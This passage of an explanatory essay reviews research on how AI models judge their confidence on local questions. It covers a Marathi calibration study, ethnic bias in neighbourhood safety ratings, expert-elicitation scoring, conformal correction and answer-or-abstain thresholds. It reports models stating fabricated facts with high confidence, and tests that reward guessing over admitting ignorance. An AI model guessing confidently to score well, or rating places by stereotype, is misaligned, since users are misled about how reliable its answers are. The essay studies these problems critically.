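The most direct evidence on local questions comes from *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model first received only the question, with an instruction not to solve it, and gave a percentage. It then answered freely. Finally, it received the question with its own answer and gave a second percentage.

Kale used 750 English trivia questions, their translations into Marathi (the main language of the Indian state of Maharashtra), and 201 local questions. Three native speakers wrote the local questions from Marathi news reports published before the models' training cut-offs. One local question asks where in the city of Nashik a national environmental tribunal halted tree-felling in 2022. Other native speakers marked the answers.

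| Model and when it stated its confidence | ECE, English | ECE, translated | ECE, local | AUROC, English | AUROC, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.567 | 0.521 |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 0.194 | 0.189 | 0.287 | 0.606 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 | 0.656 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.703 | 0.616 |

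Translating the trivia into Marathi, which leaves the required facts unchanged, added 0.010 to GPT-5.4's before-answer ECE and 0.051 to Claude's. Switching from the translated trivia to local questions in the same language added 0.216 and 0.256. This suggests that missing knowledge raised ECE much more than Marathi did. Hard questions do not raise ECE by themselves, since a model that knew none of the answers would have an ECE of only 0.05 if it gave 5% confidence every time. Most likely, the models' accuracy fell and their confidence did not fall with it.

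The drop in discrimination is less certain. GPT-5.4's English figure is 0.567, plus or minus 0.053, and its local figure of 0.521 falls within that range. The model was already close to chance at spotting its own errors in ordinary English trivia. Claude's drop from 0.656 to 0.558 is larger than the margin of error on its English figure.

Answering before judging its confidence cut GPT-5.4's expected calibration error (ECE) by about a third on the local questions but made almost no difference on English trivia. An assistant could therefore draft an answer to a local question before judging how sure it is. This does not always help. On logic puzzles, Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after it reasoned through to an answer. Kale also had annotators sort 200 wrong answers from across the study. Those containing fabricated facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and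 76% after.

Kale warns that the gap cannot be attributed to locality alone, because the local and translated questions differ in other ways. The translated trivia comes from a well-known collection published in 2017, which the models may have seen in training, whereas the local questions are about minor news events. Trivia answers were marked using matching rules, while people judged the local answers and could give partial credit. Some local questions are also too vague. For one about which city the leader of a regional party was visiting in 2023, the accepted answer is Solapur, but a party leader visits many cities in a year. Asking the 201 questions in English as well would have shown whether Marathi made them harder or easier.

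The study tested only two models, so it also cannot show that language never matters. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), smaller open models had an expected calibration error (ECE) roughly 0.06 to 0.19 higher in languages with little training text than in languages with plenty of it. The answer to every local question in the two-model study had appeared in a newspaper, so this test leaves out unwritten knowledge too.

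### When a stereotype looks like certainty

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately only if they can tell it which answers were right. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning works when answers can be checked exactly, as in mathematics, but is fragile otherwise. No exact check exists for local questions such as what a street feels like at midnight.

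Training on checkable questions might still carry over to local advice. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics became much better calibrated on obscure factual questions, most of which it could not answer. The paper concludes that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge. *CalibraRL* (2026) found that the benefit varied with the pair of question sets used for training and testing. Both papers tested models on questions with published answers. On such questions, it is useful for a model to be confident in answers it produces readily, because an often-repeated answer is usually right. Stereotypes are also often repeated, so the same habit would make a model confident in them.

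In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models on profiles of invented people and varied how strongly a surname predicted facts such as birthplace. As the link grew stronger, methods based on token probabilities and activations got worse at catching false answers. Models trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also did so less often, and larger models were no better. Existing models, including GPT-5, stated higher confidence and agreed more across ten answers when the things named in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

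A neighbourhood's name can have the same effect as a surname. In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven models to rate from 1 to 10 how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The ratings partly reflected real conditions. In Chicago, GPT-4o tended to rate areas with more recorded violent crime as less safe (rank correlation −0.80). But in Los Angeles the ratings also reflected a stereotype, as all seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents, even after the researchers accounted for crime and income. For two areas alike in crime and income, one 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini rated the second 1.14 points less safe. The Chicago data could not show whether the models were responding to race or to crime, because crime and the share of Black residents rise and fall together there.

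The models' internal signals would not have exposed the problem. Nguyen and Lin reworded the question in ten ways, and among models that gave usable ratings the overall pattern never reversed. They also told GPT-4o-mini that Chicago's neighbourhoods were in Los Angeles and that Los Angeles's were in Chicago. Its ratings still correlated at 0.89 with the originals, so it was rating the name and largely ignoring the city. All seven models put at least 99% of their probability on a number rather than a refusal. But they had been told to reply with only a number, so they might still decline in conversation.

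Recognising a neighbourhood's name is not a reliable sign that a model knows the place either. Models that were better at telling real neighbourhoods from invented ones tended to show a stronger link between ethnicity and ratings, though the correlation (−0.71 in Chicago, −0.75 in Los Angeles) covers only seven models and could be due to chance. Most of the models are old, but when Nguyen and Lin compared pairs of Los Angeles neighbourhoods with similar crime rates, the newest model, DeepSeek V4, had the largest gap in ratings. Giving GPT-4o-mini the true crime ranking did not remove the penalty linked to ethnicity from its ratings.

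### Reasoning from the question

A lawyer does not need to search her memory to realise that she cannot know what two board members agreed on the phone last night. She can work it out from what sort of fact it is. A model could do the same by asking four things about a question:

- Who could know this?
- How would they have learned it?
- Would any of them have written it down where a model could read it?
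- How fast does it change?

The answers come from general knowledge about how people learn and record things, which models have plenty of. They don't depend on the model examining its own state, so a confident stereotype doesn't distort them in the same way. The model first has to split a question like "Is this street quiet and safe at night?" into one about noise and one about safety, because the two get different answers.

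| Part of the question | Who could know, and how | Would it be written? | How fast does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded assaults nearby | Police, from victims' reports | Yes, usually with an approximate location | Over months |
| Whether the lamps work | The council, from fault reports; anyone who walks past | Partly | Within days |
| Noise at four in the morning | People who sleep there, by being woken | Rarely, unless someone complains | When a delivery round or a bar changes |
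| Which stretch residents avoid, and why | Regular walkers, from experience and neighbours' talk | Rarely, and perhaps by one persistent poster | With the season, or after one incident |

A model with access to crime data has reason to be confident about the first row. If it is also confident about the last two, it should check for a source, such as a complaint, a post or something the user said. Without one, the confidence probably comes from what it learned about similar streets. The two routes work best together here, since high inner confidence about a fact that nobody would have written down is a warning, and low inner confidence about a fact that a council must publish suggests that the model should look it up.

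Researchers have tested parts of this route. In 2023, for example, Yin and colleagues tested whether models recognise unanswerable questions, although they presented this as a test of self-knowledge. Seo and colleagues object that the questions, such as "What is a happy life?", are unanswerable for everyone, so recognising them takes reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge. The objection seems right, so the result is modest evidence that models can judge a question by its kind.

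The amount written about a subject also helps to predict errors. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. When ChatGPT gave a wrong birthplace, it tended to name a famous city. The typical wrong city had 186 links to Wikipedia pages in different languages, compared with 75 for the typical right one. Adding measures of popularity to the confidence estimate cut the average expected calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050, though any correction fitted to questions with known answers would have produced part of that drop. The share of answers on which confidence and correctness agreed rose less, from 77% to 84%.

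Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, studied a decision closer to the one an assistant faces, which is whether to search before answering. They made this decision for a small Llama model using 27 features that need no signal from the model when a question is asked, including the type of question and the popularity of the things it mentions. The features did about as well as methods based on the model's uncertainty, with much less computation, but those methods set a low standard. On one set of 500 real search queries, the model searched 92% of the time when guided by the popularity features and got 49.8% right, compared with 49.6% if it always searched. Perfect decisions about when to search would have given 60.8%.

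Popularity is also a crude stand-in for whether somebody wrote a fact down. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what models can state about a subject. GPT-5.4 recalled many more facts about popular subjects than obscure ones, but the facts it stated about obscure subjects were nearly as accurate. A famous street may have thousands of pages about its architecture and none about its noise. The question about who could know a fact addresses this directly, but none of these studies had a model reason through all four questions, and none used local questions, so how well the full route works is still unknown.

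The four questions identify what sort of fact usually goes unwritten, but sometimes someone has written it down anyway, and a model cannot discover this by reasoning better about the question. If a newspaper once spent a month covering one street's delivery lorries, a model that reasoned only from the question would wrongly assume that it had no information about them. To find out whether it does, the model has to search, or attempt an answer and check where the details come from.

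## What expert elicitation teaches about the limits of a source

Checking where an answer's details come from is not enough, because the source can be wrong or overconfident. Risk analysts face this problem when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure, such as how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100. They question experts using a set procedure called expert elicitation, which assumes that experts may know a great deal and still misjudge how much they know. The same is true of a model that answers a local question and of the neighbour it might tell the user to ask.

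### From a vague question to a range

An analyst first turns the question into a quantity that everyone will interpret the same way. "Is this street quiet at night?" fails because people differ on what counts as quiet. The analyst might instead ask on how many of the next 30 nights a sound meter outside number 20 will record more than 60 decibels between midnight and 5 a.m. This doesn't fully answer the tenant's question, which is whether she will sleep, but it ensures that when two people give different answers, they disagree about the street rather than the meaning of "quiet".

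Loose wording can produce large errors. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used language models as the experts in a Delphi study, in which panellists answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the answers and then answer again. One question concerned the average ransom after a successful cyberattack. According to the briefing sheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. In each of two panels, four of the five simulated experts started from about $165,000, the product of the two figures, whereas human experts had used $550,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000. A zoning board's approval rate is similarly ambiguous, since it may or may not count applications that owners withdrew before the vote.

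*An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) recommends catching such problems with a dry run, in which one or two specialists read the questions and comment on them. Those specialists cannot join the panel, because they have worked on the test questions. The panellists may also have to declare conflicts of interest, which people usually don't ask about when they consult a neighbour on a planning dispute.

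Analysts then ask for a range, because a single figure gives no idea of how wrong it might be. The IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", splits this request into four steps:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

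Asking for the extremes first discourages people from settling on a best guess and adding a little on either side. The fourth step lets them choose a range that feels natural, which the analyst later adjusts to a common confidence level. Suppose a resident's best guess is 12 noisy nights out of 30, and they are 60% confident that the true number is between 8 and 16. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance on each side of the best guess by 90 ÷ 60, which gives 6 to 18. This assumes that the resident's 60% was right.

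In IDEA, people answer alone, discuss each other's anonymous answers, and answer again in private before the analyst averages the results. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which also starts with private judgements. After the discussion, though, a facilitator helps the experts agree on one probability distribution, the one that a rational impartial observer would hold after listening to them. Standard forms record the evidence, the judgements and the reasons, so a later reader can see what the result depended on.

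Discussion can spread a mistake as well as correct it. In the ransom study, one simulated expert in the Claude Opus 4.1 panel had read the question correctly and answered $575,000. It cut its estimate to $275,000 after a summary described an unnamed expert's estimate as notably higher than the rest. Lorenz and Fritz found out what had happened from the written reasons. A resident who thinks a street is safer than her neighbours do may also change her answer when she learns that they disagree, so it helps to have her first answer in writing.

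Expert elicitation is slow. A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that expert judgement usually needs an experienced facilitator. This is impractical for a question about one bedroom window. An assistant can still define the quantity, give a range and state its reasons, but these steps don't show whether its ranges can be trusted.

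### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model tests experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. Experts usually give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each question. An expert thinks there is only a 5% chance that the true value is above their 95% quantile.

Suppose a regular at zoning hearings answers 20 seed questions about her town. She gives three figures for each question, which divide the possible values into four bins. The analyst then counts how many of the true values fall into each bin.

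| Where the true value falls | Expected share | Expected out of 20 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below her 5% figure | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |
| Between her 5% and 50% figures | 0.45 | 9 | 5 |
| Between her 50% and 95% figures | 0.45 | 9 | 5 |
| Above her 95% figure | 0.05 | 1 | 5 |

Her 90% ranges contained only 10 of the 20 true values, an interval coverage of 50%. Cooke's model measures the mismatch with a test statistic, where M is the number of seed questions, s the observed share in each bin and p the expected share:

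T = 2M × Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

Here the sum is 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.05) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.511. Multiplying by 40 gives a T of about 20.4. The calibration score is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if her ranges were sound:

calibration score = P(χ² with 3 degrees of freedom ≥ T)

Her score is about 0.00014, which means someone with sound ranges would do this badly about once in 7,000 such tests. A higher score is better, unlike with expected calibration error, and the maximum is 1.

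Small differences between scores mean little. With ten seed questions, no expert can score above 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a question to fall in each outer bin. Hanea and Nane compare two imaginary experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that one gave the exact true value as the median four times. That expert scored 0.39 and the other 0.83, because an exact hit counts as falling in the bin just below the median. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating all scores above a threshold such as 0.05 as good.

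Calibration alone would reward vagueness, so the model also scores how much an expert's ranges narrow things down. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range of possible values and calculates the share r of it that each bin covers:

information = Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

The analyst averages this over the seed questions. One question might ask what percentage of variance applications the board approved, with an overall range of 0 to 100. If the regular answers 80, 88 and 95, her bins cover 0.80, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.05 of the range, and her information score is 1.48. A newcomer who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

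An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and it is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off α:

weight ∝ calibration × information, if calibration ≥ α

The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. The next table leaves out the cut-off and adds an invented planning clerk, assuming that each person's information score is the same on every question.

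| Person | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular at hearings | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 1.48 | under 0.1% |
| Planning clerk | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 92.5% |
| Newcomer | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 7.5% |

The newcomer knows almost nothing about the board but describes that ignorance accurately, and so gets far more weight than the regular, even though the regular's best guesses could be closer to the truth than anyone else's. The classical model gives more weight to people whose ranges are narrow and reflect their uncertainty accurately. It does not score how far their best guesses are from the truth, because there is no sensible way to add an error in decibels to an error in dollars.

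### Whether the weights hold on new questions

Weighting experts by their performance is worthwhile only if those who do well on seed questions, whose answers analysts already know, also do well on the questions that matter. Analysts seldom learn the true answers to those questions, so researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. They have disagreed for years about what these tests show.

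*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examines 33 professional applications. When Colson and Cooke used the same seed questions to set and test the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32. Using the same questions for both favours performance weighting, as the paper explains in its review of earlier literature. Robert Clemen had removed one question at a time, set the weights using the remaining questions, and used those weights to predict the answer to the removed question. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40.

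Cooke objects that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. The tester then scores that forecast against the missing tail. Whichever result is removed, the expert who gave it the lower chance gets more weight.

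To reduce this problem, Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, averaging over every possible split. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting on calibration and information combined in 26 of the 33 studies. Its calibration score was only about three quarters that of equal weighting, but its information score was about twice as high, so the gain came from narrower ranges. Cooke invented the method, so he is not a neutral judge, though the paper also describes a study in which equal weighting did better at every size of training set.

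*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) adds evidence from simulated panels. Weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by roughly 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the optimised cut-off, which went almost entirely to one or two experts, improved little or not at all on equal weights. For someone weighing a few local opinions, the safest reading is that a seed test can identify a person to discount, but a top score doesn't justify ignoring everyone else.

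### Testing models as if they were experts

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for estimates and 95% ranges on 400 population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The questions came from four datasets on personality, American health, health by country, and jobs. The ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings, far below the 95% intended. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 43% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 about 10%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

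More reasoning effort did not significantly improve accuracy across the reasoning models, although GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value to 39% between low and medium effort. The models' ranges became wider with more effort but did not contain the truth significantly more often. On American health questions, the models' estimates also tended to be too low, with a median of 18.0% compared with a true median of 40.3%. If a model tends to guess low when it is unsure, widening the range around its guess solves only part of the problem.

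In a smaller experiment with 25 questions from each dataset, web search made results worse overall. Search beat the model's unaided estimate on only 39.8% of questions. The typical error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 seemed to improve, though not significantly. Hobor and colleagues describe six models in their methods but report results for four, so this evidence is preliminary. They also chose statistics that no published source states word for word, so searches could find only related figures. Published sources often don't state the answer to a local question either, and a model that looks for one board's approval rate may find a county average and move its estimate towards it.

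A method called conformal correction largely restored the coverage. It widens a model's ranges according to its past errors:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and record its estimate and range for each.
2. Divide each error by the width of the stated range.
3. Take a high percentile of these ratios, q. For a 95% range, it is slightly above the 95th.
4. For a new question, extend the range by q times its stated width on each side of the estimate.

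Suppose a model estimates that a board approves 60% of applications, with a range of 55% to 65%. That range is 10 points wide, so if q is 3, the correction adds 30 points on each side of the estimate, giving 30% to 90%. The wider range reflects the uncertainty better, but a homeowner can do little with it. Hobor and colleagues report that q was usually between 2 and 5 and conclude that ranges must become two to five times as wide. Their formula implies four to ten times, because it adds q widths on each side of the estimate.

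They also recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, which is too few for a 95% range. With 15 answers, the formula requires the 16th-smallest ratio, but there are only 15. It needs at least 19 answers to give a finite range, and with exactly 19, the single worst error sets the width of every later range.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, used seed questions to decide which models to trust on which subject. They call their method Cooke weighting, but it replaces Cooke's two scores with one. A model's weight on a subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers, so a model that is confidently wrong loses weight quickly. For example, if one model gave every right answer 80% and another gave every right answer 30%, they would get 73% and 27%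 of the weight.

On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, a panel of seven models scored 87.8% with these weights and 83.8% with equal ones. The panel was no more accurate than the best single model, which scored 88.0%, but it made fewer confident mistakes. Wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence made up 1.8% of the panel's answers, compared with 3.3% of the best single model's.

The benefit was larger when knowledge varied by subject. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial panellists, usually reliable but confidently wrong about economics, to a panel of three real models. On economics questions, the panel scored 67.4% with equal weights, 84.7% with one overall weight per panellist, and 88.9% with separate weights for each subject. For local advice, each model would need separate weights for zoning rules and for the habits of one board. But if no model has the foreman's departure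 in its training data, weighting is only a way to choose among guesses.

Lorenz and Fritz got a more favourable result by supplying the evidence. They gave panels of five simulated experts all but one of the success rates of various AI agents on cybersecurity tests, and asked them to estimate the missing one. On three sets of tests, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the other agents.

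The success depended on what the panel was told. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and tests, the correlation on two of the three sets fell from above 0.9 to below zero. An assistant given the approval rates and descriptions of 20 named boards in a county might similarly make a good estimate for the 21st, but without those rates it would have little basis for one.

Even with full information, the simulated experts' ranges contained the truth only 39% to 80% of the time, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. Adding personas did not produce independent opinions. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists had read the summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. A model that plays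 five neighbours therefore gives much the same opinion five times, and the agreement between those answers is weak evidence about the street.

### When a resident's judgement deserves trust

Human experts often fail these tests too. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 applications of the classical model were statistically accurate. Calleo found calibration scores below 0.05 for 75% of 453 experts in an older collection of studies. Overlapping seed questions may explain some of those low scores, and if the questions carried only half the information their number suggests, the share would be 53%. These percentages come from professionals answering technical questions, so they do not carry over to residents, but they show that knowing a subject well does not guarantee that a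 person's ranges are reliable.

Testing experts is a better way to judge their accuracy than relying on their reputation. In a 2011 study, *Expert Status and Performance*, Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on a set of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. A town may likewise agree that one man knows everything about the zoning board, perhaps because he speaks at every meeting. Asking him is a sensible start, but his reputation is weak evidence of how often he is right.

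In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* was an attempt to settle a disagreement between Klein, who had studied the successes of experienced firefighters, and Kahneman, who had studied the failures of confident forecasters. They agreed that feeling confident does not show that the conditions hold. They also observed that the same professional can be skilled at some tasks and have no skill at others.

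Applied to residents, the conditions separate judgements that people usually treat as one kind of "local knowledge":

| Judgement | Are there regular patterns? | Does the resident get feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether lorries wake people at four | Yes, deliveries follow a timetable | Every night |
| How the board will vote on a porch | Some, while its members stay the same | At each hearing, for those who attend |
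| Whether a roofer's work will last | Some, but crews and materials change | Years later, and usually from one roof |
| Whether a street is dangerous | Few, because assaults are rare | Little, especially for people who avoid it |

The last row needs the most caution. Someone who crosses the road every evening to avoid a corner never finds out whether anything would have happened there, so a mistaken fear can last for decades. The housebound woman with thirty years on her street hears every lorry herself, but she knows what it is like to walk there at midnight only from what visitors tell her. She may still be right about the walk, because those reports are evidence and an outsider has less, but a model that refers a user to her should treat only her account of the lorries as first-hand.

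A roofer's former customer is in a similar position. He can say, without relying on intuition, whether the crew turned up and whether his roof leaked. But when he calls the firm "reliable", he is generalising from one job to every later one. The clerk at the builders' merchant has seen many more of the firm's orders and late payments, but may never hear about a leak. Each is a good source on a different part of the question, and asking them what they saw avoids relying on a judgement that neither has had the chance to test.

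### A seed set for one town

To test a model or a resident on a particular town, someone would have to write seed questions about that town. Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions on the same subject as the real ones, with answers that become known only after the test. They also accept questions on the same subject whose answers exist but haven't been seen by the experts, or questions on a neighbouring subject whose answers aren't yet known. They use questions on a neighbouring subject with existing answers only as a last resort.

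| | Answer becomes known later | Answer exists but is not public |
|---|---|---|
| This town | Percentage of variance applications the board approves over the next year | Number of faulty street lamps in the council's internal log last winter |
| A similar town nearby | The same percentage for that town's board | The same figure from that town's log |

Questions about future events have an extra advantage for testing models, because a model cannot have learned the answers in training or find them by searching. A tester can also collect answers that no document contains, for example by counting the lorries on a street between three and five in the morning for ten nights, or by asking 40 of a roofer's past customers whether their roof leaked within two winters. This takes work, but it makes numerical tests possible for some unwritten knowledge.

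The test is harder in small places because the counts are low. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only lower count is zero, so the expert has to give zero as the 5% quantile, which for a continuous quantity would imply a one-in-20 chance of a negative number of reefs. The same problem arises with a village board that hears two contested variances a year. A tester could ask about percentages over several years, or choose quantities that vary more finely, such as decibels or days until a permit arrives.

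Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions, up from the eight to ten in earlier guidance, but 15 questions about one town may provide less information than they seem to. The calibration formula assumes the answers are independent, and in a small town one event can change many of them. If a new chair turns the zoning board against variances, a clerk whose ranges were reasonable could miss on every question about the board. In three studies that Calleo re-analysed, 18 to 21 related seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the exact figure depended on modelling choices.

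If the hearing regular's 20 questions were worth only 11 independent ones, her calibration score would rise from 0.00014 to about 0.01. That is still a low score, but it would be much weaker evidence that she is poorly calibrated. Writing more questions about the same board may not help. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of answers has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of questions is worth at most about 15 independent ones.

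One remedy is to mix the questions, with some about the board, some about noise and some about building permits. This gives more independent evidence about a person's general habits but less about the judgement the user needs. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. For a variance application, ten questions about the board and ten about other planning matters might be a fair compromise, with separate scores for each group.

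Few towns will ever have such a set, so a developer may use questions from elsewhere to correct a model's ranges. Conformal correction guarantees the right coverage only if the new question resembles the old ones as if they had all been drawn from the same pool. Even then, the guarantee applies only to the average. If 90 of 100 questions concern well-documented cities and ten concern villages, ranges that contain the truth for all 90 city questions but only five village questions still have 95% coverage overall.

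The difference between pools can be large. In the Marathi test, the calibration error of the confidence GPT-5.4 gave before answering was roughly twice as high on local questions as on translated trivia, so a correction fitted to the trivia would probably have been far too small for the local questions.

The correction also multiplies the width of the model's stated range, so it works worst when a stereotype has made the model both wrong and sure. Suppose a model has read that American boards approve about 90% of variances, and gives a range of 87% to 93% for a town whose board approves 40%. A q of 4, learned from other places, would widen the range to between 66% and the maximum of 100%, which still excludes 40%. The q would have to be more than 8 to include it, and only questions about this town, or about unusual towns like it, could have revealed that. Those questions would also need replacing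 over time, because an election that changes three of the board's five members could make last year's errors a poor guide to the new board.

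## Choosing between answering, asking and declining

A model with well-calibrated confidence must still choose how to respond. If it assigns a 70% probability to the claim that a bar must close its terrace at 11 p.m., it can give the time, decline to answer or suggest a way to check. The best choice depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If p is the model's chance of being right, then

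expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × c

If the penalty c is t ÷ (1 − t), the expected score is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating such a threshold and its penalty in the instructions of AI tests, so that a model can decline when that is the better choice.

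| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | A local question it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Which of two cafés is likely to be open |
| 0.75 | 3 | Whether a roofer needs a licence |
| 0.9 | 9 | The last day to appeal against a zoning decision |

With a threshold of 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. A model that is 90% confident has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it answers. If it is right only half the time when its stated confidence is 90%, its average score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.0, and the user would have been better off if it had never answered, even though it followed a sound rule. A gap of 40 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is realistic for local questions, since GPT-5.4's expected calibration error on the Marathi ones was 0.42 before it answered.

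The rule also depends on the model being generally more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In the earlier example, the model gets six of ten questions right. If it is 90% confident in all ten answers, it answers every question and scores 6 − 4 × 3 = −6. If it has a calibrated confidence of 60% in all ten, it declines every question and scores 0. If it is 80% confident in five answers, four of them right, and 40% confident in the rest, it answers only those five and scores 4 − 3 = +1.

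Scoring a refusal at zero assumes that the user neither gains nor loses by it, which is often untrue of local questions. If v is the value to the user of not getting an answer, the model should answer only when

p > (c + v) ÷ (1 + c)

A homeowner who gets no answer may turn to a worse source or miss a deadline. If she loses 0.4 points as a result, v is −0.4 and the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. But if the model can decline and name someone who probably knows, and this is worth 0.4 points to her, the threshold rises to 85%, so the model has less reason to guess.

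The model rarely has enough information to determine how much harm a wrong answer would do. A visitor booking two nights and a couple buying a house may ask about a street in the same words.

### Why models answer anyway

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. They argue that producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, because a model that rarely produced falsehoods could also be used to separate the two. Nothing in the sentence "The foreman is called Dave" shows whether it is true. A model that has not learned the foreman's name cannot separate true sentences of this kind from false ones, so it will make mistakes when it produces them.

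The number of mistakes a language model makes depends partly on how many facts appear only once in its training text. In an example from the 2025 paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate", if 20% of people's birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Many local facts also appear only once, such as a vote recorded in a single set of minutes.

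This line of argument began with *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which showed that a good predictor of text should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible because the 2023 result concerns a system that only predicts text, and later training can teach a model to say that it does not know.

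Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to do this because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Errors then carry no penalty, so the threshold for answering is zero. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. It will average 70 if it guesses and score 60 if it responds "I don't know", so it will rank higher by guessing. Of ten influential tests that the team examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". CARTE and NaijaFacts, the tests on French regions and Nigerian statistics, didn't either. The title of a later paper by the same four researchers, published in *Nature* in April 2026, sums up this half of the argument: *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

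Grading can't fully explain how readily a model answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came from the same company and were graded on much the same tests, yet GPT-4o declined most of LocalBench's numerical questions and GPT-4.1 declined none. Users also have an influence. In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Many of those caveats may have been useless, but changing how tests are scored wouldn't stop users from disliking caveats.

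In The Conversation in 2025, the computer scientist Wei Xing objected on commercial grounds, arguing that people used to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. This prediction assumes that the only alternative to a guess is a bare refusal. A more basic difficulty is that penalties for wrong answers encourage a model to be careful but don't show it which of its answers are wrong.

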